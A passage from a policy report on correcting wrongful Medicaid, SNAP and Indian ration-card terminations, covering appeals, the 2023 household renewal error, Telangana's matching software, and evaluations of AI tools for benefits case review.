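| Wrongly terminated people who appeal | 100 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Correctly terminated people who appeal | 50 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
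| Share of appeals that succeed | 67% | 50% |
| Share of wrongful terminations corrected | 10% | 30% |

The clear notice leads to three times as many corrected errors, although a smaller share of appeals succeed. A state that reverses 67% of appealed decisions could still leave nine out of ten wrongful terminations in place.

Tennessee's experience partly answers Mashaw. Cases such as Caudill's led TennCare to start double-checking SSI records with the Social Security Administration. Individual complaints can therefore expose a wider fault if the agency looks for the cause. But they are unlikely to expose mistakes in people's favour, because the people who benefit have no reason to appeal. GAO reports that federal officials found a system defect in California that had kept about 175,000 people on Medicaid after they should have lost it.

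### The 2023 household renewal error

The best test of Mashaw's argument came when states resumed Medicaid renewals in April 2023 and many eligibility systems checked households instead of individuals.

Suppose a mother and her two children have an income of 160% of the federal poverty level, in a state that covers adults up to 138% and children up to 200%. The state's data confirm that the children qualify but suggest that the mother does not. The state should renew the children's coverage and send a form only to her. The faulty systems requested information about all three, and if she did not return the form, all three lost coverage. A mother who knew she earned too much to qualify might have seen little point in returning it.

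The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, discovered the problem while monitoring the renewals. CMS (2023) warned every state in an August 30 letter that household-level checks might be removing eligible people. States had 14 days to examine their systems. Joan Alker, head of Georgetown's Center for Children and Families, told the Associated Press (2023) that the problem probably involved at least half the states and could affect millions of children.

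Three weeks later, 30 states, including Washington, D.C., had reported the fault. CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) stated that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. GAO later counted 29 noncompliant states, 28 of which had removed a total of about 420,000 eligible children and adults. According to CMS officials, all of these people had regained coverage by January 2024. The remaining state fixed its system before anyone lost coverage.

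Part of the difference may come from Pennsylvania, which first reported that the error might have affected more than 100,000 people. Its human services secretary called that the highest possible figure (Meyer, 2023, *Bad tech, staffing shortages hinder Pa. as it reassesses health care coverage*). GAO found that only two states had more than 50,000 reinstatements. If these were Nevada and New York, which reported about 114,000 and 70,000, Pennsylvania's final number was at most half its first estimate.

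### Why nobody had corrected it earlier

The error was probably much older than the 2023 renewals. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Breaking News* (2023) describes it as a key cause of wrongful terminations over the previous decade. GAO likewise reports that CMS had failed to detect noncompliance with long-standing rules. Appeals during those years may have restored coverage for individual children, but they did not lead CMS to discover the systemic error.

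Many state officials did not know that their systems were wrong. Illinois had misread the federal guidance and programmed its system to check eligibility by household. Cindy Beane, who ran West Virginia's Medicaid programme, said it had never been clear that this was against the rules (Lieb, 2023, *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half-million people after computer errors*). A worker who compared a child's result with state policy might therefore have found nothing wrong, as with Michigan's felony-warrant rule.

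CMS and the states disagreed about who was responsible. Mueller reports in *State, feds differ on explaining why 100,000 Nevadans lost Medicaid coverage* that CMS called the problem a "glitch", while Nevada called the correction "updated guidance". The states' association said CMS had certified some of the systems without raising the issue. Advisory boards had also asked states to send families fewer separate forms, which may have made the household approach look like an improvement. Pennsylvania's secretary said CMS knew the state used that approach.

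The regulation supports CMS's reading of the rule, because it requires states to renew coverage for an "individual" whose data show eligibility. But the states had good reason to complain about oversight. The National Health Law Program notes that a state can face financial penalties if its Medicaid payment error rate exceeds 3%, while the one federal audit that checks for wrongful denials carries no penalty. Neither federal nor state officials had much incentive to look for eligible children who had lost coverage.

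Advocates had long suspected that children were losing coverage by mistake. When CMS announced the error, Georgetown published a simple way to look for it using state totals by age group rather than individual cases. Children have higher income limits than adults, so their automatic renewal rate should also be higher, and similar rates would suggest a fault.

Advocates and other outside groups helped find other errors more directly. GAO reports that they alerted CMS to terminations in Texas, where CMS found that system errors had removed about 100,000 eligible people from coverage. The software had ended some people's coverage without processing the forms they returned, and had miscalculated how long new mothers should stay covered. Outside groups also raised concerns about Arkansas. When some people there lost SSI, the state was ending their coverage without asking for the information needed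 to check whether they qualified under another category.

### How states restored coverage

CMS told the affected states to reinstate people and pause procedural terminations until they could prevent further losses. Maryland paused these terminations in August and restored coverage for 5,153 children, according to Maryland Matters (2023). Nevada had reinstated about 114,000 people by September 15. Meyer reported in October that Pennsylvania had not yet reinstated anyone.

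After officials identified the error, caseworkers helped correct it. Pennsylvania's system could not check people individually, so caseworkers did so by hand. New York also used manual reviews while contractors worked on a permanent repair. Caseworkers could apply the right rule, but they did so because CMS had told their states exactly what to correct.

Busy offices had to do this extra work. Kathryn Ah Wong, a mother of two, told Meyer that one Pennsylvania worker had admitted to receiving "a four-minute training" on children's coverage. Ah Wong spent months getting one son's coverage restored after what she said was a mistaken record that he had other insurance. In August, the state terminated both boys' coverage. She appealed and sent the missing income information, and staff told her this should settle the matter. In October, she tried to book doctor's appointments and learned that the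 boys still had no coverage.

Repairs can also be slow after an agency finds a fault. In Florida, a state worker testified that the agency learned in April 2023 of a glitch that cut off eligible new mothers. Fortune (2024) reports that, according to a Deloitte manager, the glitch was fixed in April or May 2024, about a year later.

The 420,000 reinstatements do not cover every child who wrongly lost Medicaid, because they concern only one error during the 2023 renewals and not the years before the pandemic. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023) points out that the total left out Texas, even though the state had already removed at least 500,000 children. Texas had told CMS that it checked people individually, but it renewed hardly anyone automatically.

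Some earlier corrections caused new problems. During the pandemic, states used manual overrides to keep people enrolled. GAO reports that some of these overrides later stopped systems from checking whether those people could be renewed automatically.

### Telangana's cancelled ration cards

In the Indian state of Telangana, officials reopened cancelled food benefits only after a court ordered them to. A ration card there entitles a family to heavily subsidised grain. To qualify, a family must have an income below a set limit, no car and no member with a regular job.

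In 2016, the state began using Samagra Vedika, software originally built for the Hyderabad police. It combines records from as many as 30 databases into a profile of each resident. Names and addresses vary between databases, so the software estimates which records belong to the same person. If it finds a close enough match with, say, a car registration, it marks the family as ineligible. Amnesty International (2024) cites reports that the software attributed cars and other assets to the wrong people.

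*How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), a Pulitzer Center investigation published with Al Jazeera, reports that officials still had to verify applications but first had to check the software's result. They could accept that result or give reasons and evidence for departing from it, so overriding the software required more justification than agreeing with it.

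The state cancelled about 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019, and it rejected 142,086 new applications. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all of these cancellations, because the state did not use it for food benefits until 2016. The Caravan links the cancellations to a search for duplicate cards using Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number. It is unclear how many cancellations resulted from each process.

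S.Q. Masood, a social activist, challenged the cancellations in court. The state's High Court dismissed the case in March 2021. On April 27, 2022, the Supreme Court of India ordered field verification of all cards cancelled under central government directives from 2016 (*S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana*, 2022). The court said the case concerned 1.9 million cards whose holders had received no hearing. Deccan Herald put the number at 2.1 million and reported that the state had used 17 criteria.

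Officials received 491,899 applications for re-verification and had processed 205,734 by July 2022. They approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%. The Pulitzer Center concludes that at least 7.5% of the cancellations were wrong, but this figure is a share of processed applications, not of all cancelled cards. Families who applied may have been more likely to qualify than those who did not. Some approved families may have become eligible after losing their cards.

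The number of wrongful cancellations could also be much higher than 15,471. Officials had not yet processed 286,165 applications, and about 1.4 million cancelled cards had no application. If 7.5% of the unprocessed applications also succeeded, the total would reach about 37,000. Reviewers may also have repeated the original error in some of the cases they rejected. The Reporters' Collective refers to more than 15,000 people wrongly denied food, but the official figure counts applications, and one card can cover a whole family.

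The state said that Samagra Vedika matched a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases and that it had corrected most of these errors. That figure may not be comparable with the 7.5%, which covers every reason for cancellation. Jayesh Ranjan, a senior state official, argued that the old system of in-person checks had been open to abuse and corruption, and that field checks had confirmed the software's accuracy. But the state refused to release the source code, and neither it nor the company that built the system published data that outsiders could use to test the claim.

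### When proof did not persuade officials

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow, lost her card in 2016. Her application to renew it was pending for four years, and in 2021 officials rejected it because the software had linked her family to a car. The software had wrongly matched her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, to a man named Syed Hyder Ali. With help from a nonprofit, she traced the car's registration to its real owner.

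Officials accepted that the software was wrong but then refused her application, saying her family earned too much. The reporters found that it did not. In January 2024, more than seven years after losing her card, she was still waiting. Her case suggests that proof of a software error may not be enough if officials can find another reason to uphold the decision.

Records also wrongly listed Maher Bee's family as owning a car. Her husband has a paralysed leg and cannot drive. In November 2023, the High Court found her eligible, but only to receive a card when the state next issued new ones.

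Masood said that local officials had once been able to explain a refusal, but "now the officials just don't know". The reporters visited three of the roughly ten families in Masood's Supreme Court petition and confirmed that the software had wrongly tagged all three. These cases show that officials sometimes favoured the software over applicants' papers, but not how often, because the families in the petition were selected for their strong complaints.

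### How the routes of correction compare

| | Who prompted the correction | Known reversals | Delay | What the person harmed had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to TennCare | Usually the enrollee or a relative | No total | Almost 11 months for Hill | Understand the notice and appeal, usually within 40 days |
| Lawyer's letter to TennCare | A lawyer | Individual cases | 1 day for Walker, 20 for Caudill, after the letter | Find a lawyer |
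| Federal check of household renewals | CMS | About 420,000 people | Up to about 9 months | Nothing |
| Re-verification in Telangana | An activist, through the Supreme Court | 15,471 applications | About 6 years for cards cancelled in 2016 | Apply, and sometimes disprove a record |

The federal check reached the most people and required the least from them because the error followed a pattern that states could search for in their own data. The same method would not have found Patrick Guyton, whose marker was missing from its usual place, or a person whose illness did not appear in a medical claim. Individual appeals suit such cases better, but they depend on someone understanding what went wrong.

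The court order in Telangana was broad, but the published results cover only families who applied. They leave out people who did not hear about the review, had moved or had given up. Appeals likewise cover only people who file them, and even the federal check restored coverage only where officials had recognised a particular fault.

Visits to a random sample of people whose cards were cancelled, whether or not they had applied, would give a better estimate. With 2,000 visits and a true error rate of 7.5%, the result would usually fall between about 6.3% and 8.7%. Officials would have to use evidence other than the software's profile to judge whether each family was eligible when its card was cancelled. Otherwise, they could repeat the mistake they were trying to measure.

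## Simulations and pilots of AI-assisted case review

Appeals and mass re-checks correct a decision after someone has lost benefits. Several states now hope to find mistakes earlier with a preauthorization review, in which an experienced staff member checks a case after a caseworker has processed it but before the state issues benefits. If the reviewer finds a mistake, they return the case to the caseworker to correct.

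*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a state whose reviewers needed under five minutes per case to check income alone and about seven and a half minutes for a broader check. The state projected that three simple rules for choosing cases would reduce its payment error rate (PER) by about a quarter. States don't have the staff to check every detail of every case, so how they choose what to check matters a lot.

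### Risk scores, AI flags or both

Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways of directing the reviews. The first uses a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a case is to contain a payment error, based on features such as household size, income and housing costs. Reviewers start with the highest-scoring cases, but the score does not show what might be wrong, so they have to search for errors.

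The second uses AI flags that each point to a specific discrepancy. A language model would compare the documents in the file with the caseworker's entries and check the result against the state's written policy. If a pay stub covered two weeks but the income screen showed "weekly", as in the earlier example of the mother with two children, the reviewer would see a flag on that entry along with the evidence.

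The third method combines the two. Reviewers check every flag, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases that have no flags.

Chohlas-Wood used public SNAP quality control data for fiscal 2024, in which reviewers had already recorded each payment error and its cause. To imitate AI flags without using a language model, the simulation randomly missed some of the real errors and added some false alarms. The rates below are assumptions.

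| | Searching one part of a case | Checking an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting a real error | 50% | 80% |
| Share of detectable errors that get a flag | Not applicable | 80% |
| Share of flags that point to a real error | Not applicable | 80% |

In the simulation, 26 states and Washington, D.C., started with a payment error rate of 6% or more, the level at which states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The combined method brought 26 of these 27 below 6%, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone got below 6%, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time.

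### One error through the chain

The AI has an 80% chance of flagging an error it can detect, and a reviewer then has an 80% chance of correcting the flagged error, so the chance that the error is corrected is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Of 1,000 such errors, the AI would fail to flag 200 and reviewers would fail to correct another 160.

With the combined method, reviewers can still correct some of the 200 missed errors. If all 200 were in cases without any flags, and reviewers had time to search every such case, they would correct another 100, raising the maximum to 74%. The real figure would be lower, because reviewers do not search a flagged case for other errors, even if its only flag is a false alarm.

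| Chance of correction | Error the AI can detect | Error with no trace in the file |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags alone | 64% | 0% |
| Risk scores alone, if reviewers search the right part of the case | 50% | 50% |
| Both | Up to 74% | Up to 50% |

The same assumptions explain most of the difference in time per correction. Checking 100 flags takes 500 minutes and corrects 64 errors, or about 8 minutes per correction. A search takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time, so each correction takes 20 minutes even if every search covers a part of the case that contains an error. If only one search in five does, each correction takes 100 minutes. In this simplified calculation, correcting an error with risk scores alone takes between about 2.5 and 13 times as long, depending on how well the scores direct the searches.

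Chohlas-Wood also varied the assumptions one at a time. The combined method remained cheaper in most states, but the savings changed considerably.

| Changed assumption | Typical cost of risk scores alone, relative to the combined method |
|---|---|
| None | About 7 times |
| Searches succeed 80% of the time | 2.8 times |
| Risk scores reveal exactly which cases contain an error | 3.0 times |
| Searches take 5 minutes | 3.5 times |
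| Flags take 10 minutes to check | 4.2 times |
| Searches take 20 minutes | 14 times |

The assumed search time looks high. Reviewers in the state described above checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes, while the simulation allows 20 minutes for those two parts of a case. At the reviewers' speed, the advantage of AI flags might be smaller than in any of these tests, unless quicker searches also found fewer errors. The cost comparison also leaves out the cost of building the AI tool and connecting it to the eligibility system.

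The simulation also favours the AI more directly, by assuming that a false flag wastes five minutes but never causes a mistake. Navigators in the Los Angeles chatbot experiment adopted about half of the wrong suggestions that differed from their own answers. If reviewers accepted false flags at that rate, every 100 flags would lead to 64 corrections and 10 new errors. Experienced reviewers with the file in front of them would probably do better, but only a trial could show by how much.

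### What the review would not reach

An AI that reads the case file cannot find a job that neither the applicant nor any document mentions, so Chohlas-Wood treats unreported income as undetectable. In the simulation, Massachusetts had too many errors of this kind for AI flags alone to bring its error rate below 6%. In California, AI flags brought the rate below 6% with about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores alone required.

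The simulation's assumptions are more generous for human reviewers, who correct half of all errors in the parts of a case they search, including income that left no trace in the file. A ten-minute reading of the same file seems unlikely to uncover such income, because a reviewer would need to call the household or consult outside records. The results for risk scores alone may therefore be too optimistic.

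The simulation excludes wrongly denied households because the public data cover only households that received benefits and that quality control reviewers found eligible. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that the simulation does not show whether the tools would reduce wrongful denials.

The mother's pay entry shows how arbitrary this boundary can be. If she earned $650 every two weeks instead of $1,000, and someone still entered the pay as weekly, her household would remain eligible, but its benefit would fall from about $540 a month to about $200. That underpayment would count towards the PER, so the state would have a financial reason to find it. At $1,000, the same mistake leads to a denial, which is more harmful but is not counted in either the PER or the simulation.

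The AI could handle either case, since it would compare the same stub with the same screen. The state would have to run the check on proposed denials too, before sending the notices.

### What states are using

Michigan has begun using an AI case reader. David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that staff could manually review relatively few SNAP cases. According to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), he hoped the tool would scan every case "before that money goes out the door" and identify those most likely to contain a payment error.

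The tool runs on Google's Vertex AI platform. A department spokesperson said it flags discrepancies and that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. The officials described checks on payments but not on denials, and gave no accuracy results. Knezek also said the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud", although most payment errors are unintentional.

Critics recalled MiDAS, the automated system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to review unemployment claims. The state auditor later examined 22,000 cases that MiDAS had marked as fraud and found no fraud in 93% of them. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told Michigan Advance that people flagged by MiDAS could get a human to look at their case only by appealing. Unlike MiDAS, the new case reader leaves decisions to staff, but Gilman warned that reviewers need to understand the limits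 of AI or they may defer to it too readily.

Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Nevada and West Virginia have also invested in AI that analyses SNAP cases for possible problems. In June 2026, Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reported that Florida lawmakers had included money in the state's 2027 budget for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility. Some states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini, but on unemployment claims. Advocates told Axios that there was little evidence of safeguards.

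More detailed results exist for bots, an older kind of tool. The federal study of SNAP bots by Wroblewska and colleagues found a payment error rate of 4.5% among Georgia renewals that a bot had prepared, compared with 18.4% in the state's overall quality control sample. The bot checks outside records and flags problems such as income that appears in a payroll database but not on the form, so it can find some errors that an AI limited to the applicant's documents would miss.

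The comparison probably exaggerates the bot's effect because the bot handled only renewals that did not require an interview, while the overall sample also included new applications and reported changes. The 4.5% figure covers only households that received benefits, so it does not show whether the bot's flags led to wrongful denials.

Two of the three Georgia caseworkers interviewed for the study said the bot sometimes overwrote workers' changes. State officials replied that the bot's entries were different but not wrong, for example when it used another name for the same employer. Even so, a bot that replaces a worker's entry could undo a real correction. Two workers also said that about one case in ten did not return to a worker's queue after the bot finished, which could delay benefits.

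In Connecticut, several staff checked everything their bot had done. One interviewee thought this was because the agency usually sends an error back to the worker who last authorised the case, and staff did not know whether that applied to the bot's mistakes. The researchers treated the extra checking as lost time, but it is also the checking that caseworkers are supposed to provide. A state that wants bots to save time may have to accept less checking.

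| Tool | Does it check denials? | Are accuracy results public? |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's AI case reader | Officials described only checks on payments | None known |
| AI case analysis in Nevada and West Virginia | Unclear | None known |
| Florida's planned SNAP eligibility checker | Unclear | None known |
| States' Medicaid chatbots | No, they answer questions | None known |
| Georgia's renewal bot | No, it prepares renewals for a worker to decide | Yes, but only for payments |
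| Connecticut's renewal bot | No, it prepares renewals for a worker to decide | No, the study had no accuracy data |

### Current federal guidance

The latest known federal guidance on AI in SNAP is the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's memo *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP*, revised in February 2025. It still requires only notification for the bots and chatbots on its list, but it requires advance approval for AI. The memo mentions technology that flags case records for additional review, so an AI case reader like Michigan's would need approval.

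A state's request must explain how the tool would affect access to SNAP and the work of public employees, and how its design limits bias. It must also describe how the state will monitor the tool's accuracy and audit individual actions if someone appeals. The audit could help an applicant find out whether a false flag contributed to a denial. But the memo sets no minimum accuracy and does not require states to publish their results or test the tool separately on denials.

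The lighter procedure can still cover a tool that ends benefits. One of the listed bots, in Texas, compares death records with the eligibility system. If it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case so that the state sends a notice ending benefits. Someone wrongly recorded as dead would have to spot the mistake in that notice.

USDA's *Framework for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had set out broader principles under an executive order by President Biden. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, released a similar plan. According to APHSA (2024), both gave recommendations and examples of uses that could affect people's rights or safety. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

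Medicaid appears to have no current federal guidance of its own on AI in eligibility decisions. Hooper Lundy's *CHAI Releases Best Practice Guides for Responsible AI in Medicaid* describes a guide from the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, that is voluntary for states. More than 40 health care organisations contributed to the guide, which recommends transparency and human oversight.

### Nava's chatbot in the field

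Nava's chatbot helps navigators and other caseworkers understand the rules, whereas the tools described so far look for errors in a case. It answers questions in plain language from a set of approved sources and links to the passages it used. The links let caseworkers check an answer against its source, which participants in the randomised chatbot experiment could not do.

*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot. They averaged 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use declined over time. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* attributes the decline to a lack of sustained efforts to keep staff engaged.

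Use of the chatbot was higher in organisations where staff took part in training and received encouragement from managers and colleagues, and where they handled many new clients quickly instead of working with the same people for a long time. Forty percent of survey respondents said they would recommend it to colleagues. Some evidence suggested that it made the rules easier to learn and the work less stressful, but the sample was too small to be sure.

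Chen and colleagues also report that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40%. That figure comes from the randomised experiment, in which participants saw prepared suggestions without having to ask for them. In the pilot, caseworkers had to ask, and most rarely did. The benefit in everyday work is probably smaller than 40%, because the chatbot cannot correct mistakes that caseworkers don't think to ask about.

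The pilot did not measure whether caseworkers gave more accurate advice or whether more of their clients received benefits. Nava has also been piloting a tool that checks whether an applicant's documents meet the requirements. This tool could affect procedural denials more directly if it finds a missing page while the applicant is still with the caseworker.

### Turning policy into code

AI could also help with errors in the rules themselves, which a caseworker sees only one case at a time. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, published in March 2025, describes experiments in which Georgetown University researchers tested whether language models could translate SNAP and Medicaid policy into a form that software can apply.

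In one experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without the states' policy documents, it got none of the income and asset limits right, although it did well on rules that are the same nationwide. With relevant passages from the documents, it got almost everything right. One of the remaining errors, on how long approvals last in Georgia, occurred because the relevant text was missing from the document collection and GPT-4o answered anyway.

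Writing a working program was harder. The researchers gave GPT-4o the part of Georgia's manual that explains which SNAP applicants must register for work and tried three approaches.

| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| Short instructions | The program relied on the applicant's school status but never asked for it, and crashed |
| Detailed instructions | The best program of the three, but only partly correct |
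| Summary first, then an outline, then code | Mistakes built up at each step, and the program did not run |

In the third approach, the summary listed people aged 51 to 59 as having to register but left out exemptions for those who are medically unfit or caring for a child under six. In a real eligibility system, that omission could have caused exempt people to lose their benefits. The outline then wrongly exempted all carers without checking whom they cared for.

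GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models write far better code, so these failures are weak evidence of what AI can do now. But two of the problems would affect any model. Policy text can be missing or scattered across a manual, and the researchers had no test cases written by policy experts to check the code against.

Such test cases could be valuable whoever writes the program. A case with a mother over the income limit and two eligible children would have exposed the household renewal error before states sent out any forms in 2023. But whoever writes a test has to know the right answer, and Illinois had misread the federal rule, so its own experts might have written a test that the faulty system passed.

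### Checking denial notices against the law

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system that checks denials and terminations in CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. The system uses OpenAI's o1 model to translate the state's rules and the reason given in a notice into formal logic. A separate program, the solver, then checks whether the reason, the facts and the outcome are consistent with the rules. If they are not, it identifies the provisions in conflict.

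In one example, a man in San Diego lived alone, earned about $728 a month at Target, and received about $1,950 in unemployment benefits. The county ended his food assistance because his total income of $2,678 was above the limit, which the researchers put at $2,082. The solver found the explanation consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same explanation, the solver flagged a contradiction with the income rule.

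In one study, an AI system reviewed 50 appeal cases, each in its original form and with the outcome reversed, and classified about 98% of the 100 versions correctly. It was less reliable at identifying the relevant provisions, scoring 0.83 for citizenship cases but only 0.51 for income cases on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The test was fairly easy because "your income is too high, so you are eligible" is an obvious contradiction. The researchers treated all 50 original explanations as sound, so the results don't show how well the system would find defects in real notices. A notice might cite the wrong category, as could have happened to Patrick Guyton in Tennessee, or be too vague for the system to translate.

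The system also checks the explanation rather than the decision. If the mother's notice listed her income as $4,300 and the limit as $2,960, the denial would follow from those figures, and the solver would find no error unless someone gave it her true income. The system could help states with the many notices that contain errors, but finding a wrong income entry would still require comparing it with the pay stub.

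### Whether the tools look for the right errors

Supporters of the new penalties see payment accuracy as a benefit to recipients as well as taxpayers. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, argues that improper payments affect low-income households most. An underpaid family has less to spend on food, and an overpaid one may have to return the money. A tool that finds wrong pay entries could help both families.

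Lower error rates could also protect SNAP. Chohlas-Wood points to TANF, the cash programme whose costs states have long shared. Over time, states directed more of TANF's resources to other uses, and fewer eligible families received cash. If AI-assisted review keeps states' error rates below the 6% threshold, states will have less reason to restrict SNAP or leave it.

The main objection is that states will use the tools to avoid overpaying and give little attention to eligible people who don't receive benefits. Kevin Thompson, a financial adviser quoted by Blake, said states could save money through stricter verification that shuts out people "who legitimately qualify". The journalist Rebecca Plevin also warns in Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) that automating the search for errors carries risks.

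The PER includes underpayments, so the objection is too broad if it means the tools look only for overpayments. It is more convincing about denials. Suppose an AI raises 1,000 flags and 200 are false, as in the simulation. Suppose also that reviewers ask half of those 200 households for more proof, and a quarter of those asked do not reply in time. If all of these households were eligible, 25 would lose benefits through procedural denials.

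In the same example, reviewers would correct 640 real errors, so the tool could still do more good than harm. But a state that measured only its PER would see these corrections and miss the 25 denials. Chohlas-Wood recommends that trials also measure processing times, requests for documents and whether households receive the right benefits.

States could test their AI tools on denials that quality control reviewers have already examined and count how many of the known errors the tools flag, including those the original caseworker missed. Amanda Renteria, the head of Code for America, told Axios that states should try new systems in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. A sudden drop could reveal a serious fault, but a few extra wrongful denials each week would be hard to see without checking individual cases.
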